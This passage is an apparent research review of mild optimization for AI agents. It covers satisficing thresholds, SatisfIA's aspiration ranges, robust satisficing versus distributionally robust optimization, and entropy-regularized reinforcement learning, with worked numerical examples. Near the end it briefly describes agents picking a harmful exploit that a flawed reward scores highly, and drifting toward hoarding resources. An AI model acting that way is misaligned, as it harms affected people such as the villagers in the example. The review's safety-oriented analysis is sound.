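A steady decline is harder to notice than a sudden drop. If the reward falls by d at each step, the threshold follows it down and settles d/a above it. Suppose a reward of 10 falls by 0.01 per step, a = 0.1, and the agent starts searching only when the reward is more than 0.5 below the threshold. The gap never exceeds 0.1, so after 500 steps the reward has fallen to 5 and the agent has never searched for anything better. With a fixed threshold of 10, it would have started searching just after step 50.

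A fixed threshold gives the agent a warning signal that an adaptive one can erase. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that an agent can't observe its regret, because it doesn't know what the best option would have yielded, but it can observe how far its rewards fall short of its threshold. One compromise is an adaptive threshold with a fixed floor, perhaps with an alert to a person when rewards drop below the floor. This limits how much decline the agent can get used to, but the agent still needs a fallback for when it can't reach the floor.

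### Where adaptive learners end up

Economists have studied the long-run behaviour of such learners, mostly in games. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, analysed two satisficers who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their model, a player changes its action only if its last payoff fell below its aspiration level, and the probability of a change depends on the shortfall. Aspirations adjust with experience and occasionally jump at random. They proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

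A hypothetical example partly explains why. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. When both players' aspirations are around 2, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both, and after any other outcome a dissatisfied player may switch. Slow updating gives them time to reach cooperation before their aspirations fall to 1, when mutual defection would satisfy them too.

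Satisficing does better here, because two players who each picked the action with the higher immediate payoff would defect every time. Each player also faces a kind of changing environment, since the other player is learning too. But the payoffs stay fixed and the theorem describes the long run, so it doesn't show how well these players would cope if the game changed.

Initial aspirations can matter as well. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, found that similar learners can settle on several different outcomes, each reachable from a sizeable range of initial aspirations. A bad spell could have the same effect as a low starting point. If it lowers aspirations far enough, the agents may settle on a worse outcome and stay there after conditions recover.

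*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies a single learner that becomes more likely to repeat an action when the payoff is above its aspiration level, and less likely when the payoff is below it. The paper finds that letting the aspiration level adjust may improve the learner's long-run performance, because with a fixed level the learner might be dissatisfied with even the best strategy available. But adjustment also leads to *probability matching*, which means choosing options roughly in proportion to how often they pay off.

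Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 in 70% of trials, another does so in 30%, and both otherwise give 0. If the aspiration is between 0 and 1, every win makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice and every loss makes it less likely, whichever option it chose. A learner that matches these probabilities chooses the better option 70% of the time and averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 per trial, compared with 0.7 for always choosing it. The one advantage of matching in a changing environment is that the learner keeps trying the worse option and would notice if it improved.

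### When the threshold follows the best option

A designer who dislikes this drift could tie the threshold to the best reward available instead of the agent's own average. Then only the best option passes, which makes the satisficer a maximizer. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a threshold halfway between the best and second-best arms "optimal" for this reason. But a small change in rewards can stop such a threshold from separating the arms. If the arms give rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.7. If both rewards then fall by 0.2, neither arm passes, and if both rise by 0.2, both arms pass.

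Shinriki and colleagues tested a version of RS that adjusts its threshold from evidence. It lowers an unreachable threshold towards the highest average reward so far, and moves it closer as evidence accumulates that no other arm is better. Suppose the original threshold is 0.9 and the two arms have averaged 0.6 and 0.4. After ten trials of the worse arm, the adjusted threshold is 0.76, and after 50 trials it is 0.604. At that level the agent plays the better arm nearly all the time. In their simulations with a threshold of 1, this version fell less far short of the best arm than either the unadjusted version or SAT-UCB+. But this measure favours agents that become optimizers, and the arms' reward probabilities never changed during a run.

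Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, use a moving threshold in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the value of each action. The designer sets one overall target for the return, which is the total reward from one attempt at the task. In each situation the agent then uses the threshold:

β × target + (1 − β) × highest estimated action value

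β is the fraction by which the agent's recent average return falls short of the target, or 0 if it doesn't. One of their tasks was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, and the target was 195. If the recent average is 156, β is 0.2, and if the highest estimate is 160, the threshold is 167. No action passes, so the agent explores. Once the average reaches 195, β is 0, the threshold equals the highest estimate, and only the top action passes. The agent therefore maximizes its estimates precisely when it has met its target.

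This method outperformed the standard algorithm DQN on CartPole, and also on a navigation task when the reward was hard to reach. A fall in returns raises β and restarts exploration, which is a useful response to change, but this happens gradually because returns are averaged over 100 attempts. If a worn motor limited the best possible return to 150, β could never drop below about 0.23, and the agent would never stop exploring. Tsuboya and colleagues suggest that the method could adapt to nonstationary environments because it kept visiting places far from the reward after learning the task, but they didn't test this by moving the reward.

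Following the best option also brings back the problem with Armstrong's percentage cut-off, that one high-scoring exploit can exclude every honest option.

### Targets with a ceiling

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are ranges, which it calls *aspirations*. A climate-managing system, for example, would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than maximize some function of temperature and income.

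The top of the range can rule out maximizing, as with Armstrong's agents with two limits, but the range applies to an expected total, so extreme outcomes can still average to a value within it. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial average temperature, which could meet its target on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore looks for algorithms that reach the target through moderate actions.

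The basic algorithm first computes the lowest and highest expected totals still possible from each state and each action. The agent uses these *feasibility intervals* to see which targets it can still meet. It then passes its target from state to action and from action to the next state.

In one of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the target is an average of three apples.

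1. Walking can yield from 3 to 6 apples on average and public transport from 2 to 4. Both intervals contain 3, so the agent may choose either. Say it chooses public transport.
2. Its target of 3 is halfway along the interval from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, where the interval runs from 3 to 6, it takes the halfway point there as its new target, which is 4.5. If it ends up back at home, the target becomes 0.
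3. At the market, it buys three or six apples with equal probability, which averages 4.5.

The overall average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, as required. The agent raised its target at the market to make up for the times it fails to get there. It comes home with exactly three apples only a third of the time, whereas if it had walked, it would have bought three every time. Both options meet the required average, and the algorithm allows a preference for either one.

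*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several measures at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is a region in a space with one dimension per measure. The exact feasible region can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler region inside it. With two measures, this is a triangle whose corners are the expected results of three fixed policies.

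In each state, the agent picks one candidate action freely and a few others that can pull the average back in different directions. For each action, it shifts the target region to fit what that action can achieve, shrinking the region if necessary. It then mixes the actions so that their targets average to a region inside the original one. For example, if there is one measure with a target of 4 to 6, the target for the freely chosen action might have to shift to 7 to 9, and the target for a counteracting action to 1 to 3. An even mix gives 4 to 6. If the agent narrows the two ranges to their midpoints, 8 and 2, it can take the action it prefers two-thirds of the time, because 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 2 = 6. Narrowing the ranges leaves the agent less freedom later, since it then has exact targets to hit.

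Dima and colleagues proved that if the original target is feasible, this procedure always meets it in expectation. At each step, the average of the targets the agent passes forward lies inside its current target, so over all the steps the expected total lies inside the original target. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method doesn't take much more computation than ordinary planning.

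Under this scheme, an agent can start as a satisficer, with a target range that runs from some minimum up to the highest attainable total. As the range shrinks, its upper end may fall below the maximum attainable in later states. From then on, the agent avoids maximizing in situations where a satisficer would not avoid it.

### Using the remaining freedom

Many policies usually meet a given range, so designers can choose among them for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria. One is low variance, which would favour walking to the market. Another is similarity to a default policy, perhaps learned from people. A third, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to or malfunctioned. Suppose the agent could bring about any of 1,000 equally distinct futures from one state but only two from another, and chance plays no part. The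 scores are then log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and log 2 ≈ 0.7. The criterion steers the agent away from the first state, and so from positions of great influence.

They advise against minimizing any of these scores, since a safety score can be as flawed as any other proxy. They recommend that the agent instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely, and argue that a random adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible when harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, but the agent has no trusted base distribution to ensure they are rare unless the designers supply a default policy.

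The SatisfIA project also showed that simple criteria meant to produce moderate behaviour can lead to extreme actions. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If its designers tell it to keep its target near the middle of what is still feasible, it picks six apples, the maximum, on each of the first two days. If they tell it to keep each day's amount small, it does nothing for four days, picks two on the fifth, and then has to pick six on each of the last two. Under both rules the agent considers only the next step, so the project turned to criteria that take later steps into account, such as disordering potential.

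### When the world model goes out of date

These guarantees all require a correct world model. Dima and colleagues assume a finite environment in which no state recurs and the agent knows the probability of every transition. SatisfIA takes a fixed, good enough model as a working hypothesis in order to solve decision-making problems before learning problems. The agent adjusts its targets after good or bad luck, but only if its model includes that kind of luck.

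Suppose public transport gets worse without the agent's knowledge, and the agent now reaches the market only a third of the time. It still aims for 4.5 apples when it gets there, so its average falls from 3 apples to 1.5. If public transport instead becomes perfectly reliable, the average rises to 4.5. The second case matters more for safety, because the agent exceeds the ceiling meant to restrain it. If the agent had walked, neither change would have affected it.

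If the agent notices the change and corrects its model midway, it can recompute what is feasible and carry on. The guarantee then applies again from that point only if the remaining target is still feasible. If it isn't, the natural fix is to aim for the nearest feasible value, but when the target is too high, that value is the maximum. An agent with a ceiling would then behave just like a satisficer that can't reach its threshold.

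How easily this happens depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose frost cuts the daily limit from six apples to four after the fourth day. The agent that waited needs 14 apples in three days and can get at most 12, so it has to pick as many as it can every day. An agent that had picked two a day needs only six more. The one that picked 12 at the start needs only two, so the rule that produced extreme actions early on also gives the best protection against the frost. The motive for picking early is the same as for holding a reserve of fuel, and designers can't get full protection and full moderation together.

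SatisfIA's agents become inactive after each task until someone gives them another. People can therefore supply a new model and a new range between tasks, and short tasks leave less time for either to go out of date. This also means a person decides whether to lower the standard and can consider what it was for, which an automatic rule cannot do.

### Learning the target range by trial

An agent that has to discover changes for itself needs to learn, and the results for learning agents are weaker. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a report on a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised, adapted Q-learning and DQN to aim for a given expected gain instead of the highest one. Preliminary results were promising in bandit problems, but the agents fell short in more complex settings. The project then switched from learning to planning because most of the difficulties came from the learning algorithms,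 not the aspirations it was meant to study.

Dima and colleagues still think learning is possible, and mention preliminary experiments with a single measure that support this. But the feasibility intervals come from two imaginary policies, one that maximizes the measure and one that minimizes it. An agent with a correct model can calculate what these policies would achieve without following them. Without such a model, it has to estimate both extremes from experience, and may have to do so again after every change. The design is meant to avoid trying extreme actions in the real world to find these limits, so the relearning would have to happen in a simulation or from records of what others have done.

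## Does aiming for a target protect performance when the model of the world is wrong?

SatisfIA's guarantees depend on a correct model of the world. Robust satisficing, a method from operations research, is for decision-makers who expect their model to be wrong. Among the options that would be good enough if the model is right, they choose the one that best limits the damage if it is wrong. This is the strongest formal case that satisficing makes an agent robust.

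### Fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou published the standard version of the problem in 2023. The decision-maker has an estimate P₀ of how likely various conditions are, usually from past data, and chooses a target τ (the threshold). An option must then satisfy this inequality for every distribution P over those conditions:

expected reward under P ≥ τ − k × distance between P and P₀

An option's *fragility* is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which this holds. It is the fastest rate at which the shortfall from the target can grow as conditions move away from the estimate. The robust satisficer picks the option with the lowest fragility. If P equals P₀, the distance is zero, so the option must meet the target under the expected conditions.

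Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops and estimates a 10% chance of drought each year. Distance here is the change in that chance, and the target is 80.

| Crop | Normal year | Drought year | Average at 10% drought | Average at 50% drought | Fragility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | 110 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 78 |
| Sorghum | 92 | 72 | 90 | 82 | 9 |

The fragilities come from the worst case, in which every year is a drought year and the chance of drought has risen by 0.9. Wheat then falls 70 short of the target, so its fragility is 70/0.9 ≈ 78. Sorghum falls only 8 short, so its fragility is about 9.

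An optimizer plants wheat. An ordinary satisficer with a threshold of 80 would accept either crop, so it might plant wheat too. The robust satisficer plants sorghum, which earns 10 a year less than wheat if the estimate was right and 22 more if droughts rise to 50%. This protection comes from minimizing fragility, and the target allows the farmer to give up some expected reward for it.

Aiming for a target protects performance only if the target is low enough. At a target of 95, sorghum no longer qualifies, so the robust satisficer plants wheat. At 100, the best average available, robust satisficing is the same as ordinary optimizing, and above 100 no option qualifies.

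*Every distribution* means every distribution over the conditions the farmer has listed. If a new pest halves the sorghum yield, the guarantee fails, because it depends on sorghum paying 92 in a normal year. So the method protects against wrong probabilities, but not against conditions missing from the farmer's list.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) depicts the guarantee as a cone with its tip at the target and sides that slope down as the disturbance grows. The least fragile option has the widest cone. The paper also considers a curved version, where the permitted shortfall is k × distance raised to a power p. With k = 1 and p = 2, a disturbance of 0.5 permits a shortfall of 0.25, and a disturbance of 2 permits a shortfall of 4.

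### Fixing the size of the shift instead

The more common method is *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). The decision-maker fixes a radius r, considers every distribution within that distance of the estimated distribution, and picks the option with the best worst case.

With r = 0.05, the farmer prepares for a drought chance of up to 15%, where wheat averages 95 and sorghum 89, so the farmer plants wheat. With r = 0.2, the worst case is a 30% chance, where wheat averages 80 and sorghum 86, so the farmer plants sorghum. The choice changes at r = 0.125. If the farmer prepares for 15% and the true chance is 50%, DRO gives no protection, because the farmer has planted the same crop as an optimizer would.

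A robust satisficer doesn't have to say how large the shift might be, but its guarantee weakens as the shift grows. In the example, a 40-point rise in the chance of drought reduces the guaranteed average for sorghum from 80 to about 76. (The true average is 82, so the guarantee is cautious.)

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed an earlier version called *info-gap decision theory*. Given an estimate and a minimum acceptable result, it recommends the option that stays acceptable over the widest range of errors in the estimate. If the farmer needs at least 80, wheat is acceptable until the chance of drought reaches 30% and sorghum until it reaches 60%, so info-gap theory also recommends sorghum.

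The two methods can rank options differently because info-gap theory measures how far conditions can move before an option fails, while robust satisficing measures how quickly the shortfall can grow. Suppose the farmer could also plant millet, which pays 80.5 in a normal year and 75.5 in a drought. Millet averages exactly 80 at the estimated chance of drought, so any increase in that chance takes it below the target, and info-gap theory ranks it last. But its fragility is only 5, so the robust satisficer prefers it to sorghum. Millet still averages less than sorghum unless the chance of drought exceeds 77%. Raising the target to 85 would exclude millet, but a robust satisficer with a low target can give up a lot of reward to prevent small shortfalls.

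The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich pressed the main objection to info-gap theory, which is that it works outward from one estimate. The theory is meant to guide decisions under severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be badly wrong, and an option that does well near a poor estimate may do badly under the conditions that actually occur. Sniedovich also argued that the theory is a special case of the much older maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case.

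Robust satisficing partly answers the first objection, since its inequality covers every distribution, not only those near the estimate. But it still measures distance from the estimate, so the guarantee is weak when the estimate is bad. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy under deep uncertainty and raise two challenges to it. A natural question is why someone who cares about robustness should stop at "good enough" when they could choose the best balance between robustness and reward.

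### Learning which option is least fragile

The farmer knew what each crop pays in each kind of year, but the agent in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) has to learn its rewards by trial. In each round the agent receives an estimated distribution of conditions, chooses an action, and then sees the actual condition and a noisy reward. The paper's algorithm, RoBOS, keeps a statistical model of the reward for every combination of action and condition. It calculates each action's fragility from optimistic estimates of those rewards and takes the action with the lowest estimated fragility. The optimistic estimates lead it to try actions it knows little about.

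They proved two bounds. One shows that satisficing regret, which they call lenient regret, is at most the regret from learning plus a term proportional to the sum of all the shifts. In favourable cases, the regret from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If the estimate is wrong by the same amount in every round, the second term grows linearly with the number of rounds. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because even the least fragile action may miss the target after a shift.

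The other bound doesn't depend on the size of the shifts, but it uses an easier standard. *Robust satisficing regret* counts only the shortfall below τ − k × distance, where k is the lowest fragility available. In the two-crop example with a drought chance of 50%, this standard is about 76. An option that averaged 77 would have no robust satisficing regret, although it would fall 3 short of the target every year. An agent with low regret on this measure has learned to choose about as well as a robust satisficer with full knowledge, but it may still miss its target.

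The proofs assume that some action meets the target under the estimated distribution. This resembles the realizability assumption in bandit problems, except that it concerns the conditions the agent expects, so the target may be unreachable under the true conditions.

Saday and colleagues compared RoBOS with a DRO algorithm on an artificial problem. The estimated conditions had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the true ones had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. They set the target at 60% of the highest possible reward, and only one action met it under the true conditions. RoBOS found this action, as did the DRO algorithm when its radius equalled the true shift. When the radius was a third of the shift or three times the shift, the DRO algorithm settled on a different, worse action in each case and missed the target in every round after that.

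The target in this test happened to lead RoBOS to the right action. In tests with a range of targets, some low ones led it to choose an action with a lower reward, for the same reason that a target of 80 leads the farmer to choose millet.

Their other test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The algorithm chose an insulin dose after a meal based on the patient's estimate of the carbohydrates in it, which is often wrong. The target was a blood glucose level of 112.5 mg/dl, and anything within 10 mg/dl was good enough. The reported carbohydrate amounts ranged from 20 to 80, and the true average was up to 6 higher or lower. DRO could do better than RoBOS when it was given the exact size of the shift in every round, but RoBOS did better when the figure given to DRO was too high or too low.

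The insulin case also shows why a target can be easier to set than a radius. Doctors already use a safe range for blood glucose, but few could say how far the actual distribution of a patient's counting errors might be from the assumed one.

### Planning towards a target return

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, applied the idea to Markov decision processes. Their planner has the true rewards but only an estimate of the transition probabilities, and it searches for a policy that reaches a target return if the estimate is right.

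The planner describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. These frequencies have to be consistent with the transition probabilities, since an agent can't be in a state more often than it arrives there. If the probabilities change, the planned frequencies may no longer be consistent with them. The planner minimizes how fast the total inconsistency across all states can grow with the size of the change.

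Ruan and colleagues tested the method on three small problems against an ordinary planner and two robust ones. One robust planner prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a radius, and the other uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO). In one experiment, they gave the planners the true probabilities, then changed those probabilities and measured the resulting policies' returns over 1,000 samples. The table covers *river swim*, in which an agent moves left or right among ten states. The last column is the return each planner predicted plus the median difference that Ruan and colleagues report.

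| Planner | Predicted return | Median actual return after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing, target 90% of the best return | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| DRO, radius 0.3 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

Ruan and colleagues correctly emphasize that robust satisficing makes much higher predictions than the other robust methods and still usually achieves them, which is useful to anyone who has to budget on the prediction. But the policies earned almost the same amount, with the ordinary planner's earning slightly more than the robust satisficer's. The other two problems show the same pattern. In a machine-repair problem, the median actual return was 113.4 for the ordinary planner and 112.5 for robust satisficing with a 90% target. In a grid world, the figures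 were 53.5 and 53.4. Robust satisficing gave a more accurate forecast in these tests, but its typical return was no higher.

Robust satisficing did improve returns in another experiment, in which the planners had to estimate the probabilities from limited data. Ruan and colleagues tested each policy on 5,000 runs of 100 steps. In most cases, robust satisficing had the best average returns and the best returns in bad runs (the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles). The planners' models were wrong because they were based on too few observations, and the environment itself stayed the same.

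Simon's satisficer saves effort by stopping early, but a robust satisficer has to solve a harder problem than an optimizer does. With 17 states and 17 actions, a leading commercial solver needed about 552 seconds for the robust satisficing problem and 9 seconds for the ordinary robust problem. Ruan and colleagues wrote an algorithm for robust satisficing that reached an approximate solution in about 9 seconds, and a faster variant needed about 3 seconds.

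### How performance depends on the target

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out a gap in earlier theory. Most guarantees for DRO cover either performance when nothing changes or the worst case over all distributions within the radius, but not performance under the particular distribution a decision meets. The bounds also tended to get worse as the radius grew, so they couldn't explain why anyone would want a larger one. An earlier bound for robust satisficing did cover shifted conditions, but it always got worse as the target became easier, and it needed enormous amounts of data when there were many uncertain quantities. With ten, halving the statistical error took about 1,000 times as much data.

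In their new bounds, halving that error takes four times as much data. The bounds limit the extra loss compared with the best decision for the new conditions. Apart from terms that are similar for all three methods, they are:

- ordinary optimizing: L × d
- DRO: L × (the part of d beyond the radius) + a penalty that grows with the radius
- robust satisficing: k × d + ε

Here d is the distance between the old and new distributions, and L is the fastest rate at which any decision's loss can change with conditions. The fragility of the chosen decision is k, and ε is how far the target falls short of the best achievable result under the old conditions. Since k is never more than L, robust satisficing reduces the loss from each unit of shift. In exchange, it may do worse than the best achievable result by ε even if nothing changes. An easier target increases ε and usually reduces k.

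Their simplest example has one setting, x, between 0 and 1, and one condition, z. The loss is the distance between x × z and 1. For instance, x could be how far open a valve is, z the water pressure, and 1 the desired flow. In the data, z is always 1, so the optimizer sets x = 1. The robust satisficer sets x = 1 − ε. The table shows the loss at several pressures.

| Pressure z | Optimizer (x = 1) | Robust satisficer, ε = 0.2 | Robust satisficer, ε = 0.6 |
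| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 (as expected) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

DRO with any radius below 1 also sets x = 1, so it gives no protection here. The robust satisficer does much better if the pressure rises a lot, but worse if the pressure stays the same or falls to a half. With ε = 0.6, it does worse than the optimizer at every pressure between 0 and about 1.4. The guarantee limits how bad the outcome can get, but securing that limit can mean much worse performance in the conditions that actually occur.

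Choosing ε well requires some knowledge of the shift, because no one can tell from data collected before the change how much protection the agent will need. Li and colleagues therefore compared the methods when the decision-maker has partial knowledge of it.

If the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, their bounds favour DRO, which can use that size as its radius. They tested this on a shop that stocks two products, where running out costs more than having stock left over. Over 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing. Robust satisficing also did worse overall than ordinary optimizing, and its results worsened as the shifts grew. This is probably because the target was too loose. They set it to the loss an ordinary optimizer would suffer in the worst direction, which allows poor decisions in all the other directions.

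If the direction is known but the size isn't, robust satisficing can do better, provided the decision-maker has underestimated the size by enough. The condition in their theorem is:

guessed distance/true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

If robust satisficing halves the sensitivity to shifts (k/L = 0.5), its bound is tighter when the guessed distance is at most half the true distance. These are upper bounds on the losses, so the actual losses may not follow the same order.

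Li and colleagues also simulated ten stores that order stock before they know the demand. Once they know it, the stores can move stock among themselves or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand averaged 20 per store in the data and then rose by a little over 1 per store if the increase was spread evenly. The planners knew that demand would rise but not by how much.

When the guess about the rise was far too low, robust satisficing had lower average costs than DRO, and both generally beat ordinary optimizing. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of ordering early. At 5 per unit, DRO bought far too much and did much worse than the other two methods. At 20 per unit, DRO could beat robust satisficing, which ordered more as the guess increased and could cost more than ordinary optimizing. Robust satisficing generally did better in the most expensive 5% of cases,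 whatever the price.

*Iterative Robust Satisficing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the method to neural networks. Its training algorithm searches for a network that reaches a target level of performance on the training distribution and whose performance drops as little as possible as the data depart from that distribution. On tasks such as classifying images when some categories are rare, this improved results for minority and worst-case groups without reducing overall accuracy. Each training step takes about as much computation as a standard one.

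### When a robust optimizer does as well

In *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, Wang, Ran and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same family of solutions for a broad class of problems. For each target, there is a radius at which DRO makes the same decision as robust satisficing. In the two-crop example, a target of 80 and a radius of 0.2 both lead to sorghum. A DRO user who happened to pick the matching radius would therefore do as well as someone using robust satisficing.

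In practice, the choice between distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and a target depends on which people can set well, DRO's radius or the target. An engineer who knows the largest load a bridge will carry should probably use DRO. So should anyone who expects an adversary to push conditions in the worst direction, because Li and colleagues found that DRO has the tighter bound in that case unless its radius is much too small. A target is more useful when people know what result they need but can't say how wrong their model might be.

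This weakens the claim that these agents are robust because they satisfice. An optimizer can be just as robust if it accounts for model error, and a satisficer that ignores model error, like the farmer who accepts the first crop worth 80, may not be robust at all.

### A wrong goal

A robust satisficing agent settles for a target reward, then looks for the option with the lowest fragility it can find among those that meet the target. This isn't mild optimization in the sense of limiting how hard an agent searches. The agent also has no base distribution to keep it close to what people do, and it doesn't choose at random.

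The robust satisficer's guarantee also depends on the reward being correct. Suppose the farmer's software can recommend pumping groundwater from beneath a neighbouring village. Pumping scores 90 in any weather, but the score leaves out the harm to the village. At a target of 80, this plan has zero fragility, so the robust satisficer always chooses it. An ordinary satisficer that picks at random among wheat, sorghum and pumping would choose it a third of the time. The optimizer would plant wheat, because wheat has the highest expected score.

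The example is contrived, but the pattern may be fairly common. Plans that secure a result whatever happens often involve taking control of resources, so an agent that minimizes fragility has a reason to hoard them, like the agent with the fuel reserve. Goodhart's law applies to measured fragility too, since a search for the least fragile option favours options whose fragility the agent has underestimated.

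Designers can extend the guarantee to a goal they are unsure of by including their doubt in the model. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the village depends on the groundwater, in which case the plan is worth −200. The plan's average value is still about 87, which meets the target, but its fragility rises from zero to about 283, so the robust satisficer plants sorghum. This works because the designers already suspected the harm and quantified it. If they leave it out of the model, the plan will be worth 90 under every distribution the agent considers.

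## How have mild optimizers done in experiments where conditions change?

A robust satisficer plans for conditions its designers have listed. Most trained agents have no such list, so researchers usually train them in one environment, change something, and measure how well they still perform. To show whether mild optimizers are both safer and more robust, an experiment must compare them with a maximizer, change the environment, and record harm separately from reward. Each of the following experiments omits at least one of these steps.

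### A bridge that moved by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small grid environments for testing agents. In the *lava world*, an agent must avoid a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps, then moved the bridge over the lava up or down by one cell. In the changed world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5.

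A maximizer has little reason to keep away from the lava if the shortest path runs along its edge, because staying farther away loses points and gains nothing unless the bridge moves. Leike and colleagues suggested fixing this with either a policy that detects where the lava is and reacts, or a cautious one that stays as far from it as possible.

But excessive optimization explains only part of the result. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. The agents stuck against a wall had failed to generalize to a layout they never saw in training, rather than pursued their score too hard. Accepting a lower score during training wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

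Leike and colleagues also mentioned *entropy regularization*, a bonus for acting unpredictably, as a promising approach. A2C already had such a bonus, but its weight started at no more than 0.1 and fell to 0.01 or zero halfway through training, so the experiments barely tested the idea.

Another of their environments shows more clearly how randomness can help. An adversary guesses which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. Rainbow did reasonably well while it still took many random actions to explore, but did badly once it took few. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible. Choosing at random is the optimal policy there, though, so A2C succeeded as an optimizer.

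### Why a bonus for randomness can help

Entropy-regularized agents maximize:

total reward + α × entropy of their action choices

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and about 0.69 for one that picks evenly between two actions. The weight α controls how mild the agent is. At α = 0 the agent is an ordinary maximizer, and as α grows it comes closer to acting at random. For a single choice, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(reward/α). A KL penalty produces the same policy when the base distribution gives every action the same probability. The agent is therefore a mild optimizer without a *trusted* base distribution.

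*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing worst-case reward when an adversary can alter the reward function within certain limits. In one of the paper's examples, two arms have rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary can cut these by x and y, as long as e^x + e^y is at most e^2, or about 7.4. The table shows how three policies perform.

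| Policy | Average reward before the change | Average after the worst change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the first arm | 2 | 0 |
| Each arm half the time | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| First arm 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.31 |

If the agent always picks the first arm, the adversary can use its whole budget on that arm. An entropy bonus with α = 1 produces a policy that picks the first arm 73% of the time. Against this policy, the adversary has to divide its budget between the arms, and its most damaging change leaves both worth 0.31.

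In this example the adversary can't take more than 2 points from any arm, so the guarantee covers moderate errors in the reward but not a catastrophe that the designers forgot to include. A quantilizer's bound covers even a huge hidden harm, provided that people rarely cause it. An entropy bonus can make such a harm more likely, because it rewards variety of any kind. If 20 routes score equally well and one runs through a hospital ward, then even if no person would ever take that route, the agent will take it one time in 20.

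Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee covers changes in the dynamics only if the agent is trained on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original. The logarithm makes the agent averse to risk, since a reward of 100 then counts only twice as much as one of 10. The pessimistic reward also includes a bonus for situations whose outcomes are naturally unpredictable, and this bonus can be hard to calculate without a good model of the environment.

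The resulting policy has a guaranteed minimum reward in every environment within a certain distance of the original. That distance is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so designers can extend it by raising α. Within it, the adversary may make large changes in a few situations or small ones in many. Tolerating more changes doesn't ensure good performance, since an agent that acts entirely at random tolerates the widest range but earns little reward to begin with.

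*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any collection of possible reward functions, there is some reward for which entropy-regularized training produces the policy with the best worst-case performance across the collection. But the proof builds that reward from the policy's own action probabilities, so designers would have to find the policy before they could write down the reward.

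### Obstacles, pucks and pegs

Eysenbach and Levine tested these ideas on simulated robots. In one task, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. They then put an obstacle in the way. An ordinary maximizer had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularized agent had learned many routes and often got around it.

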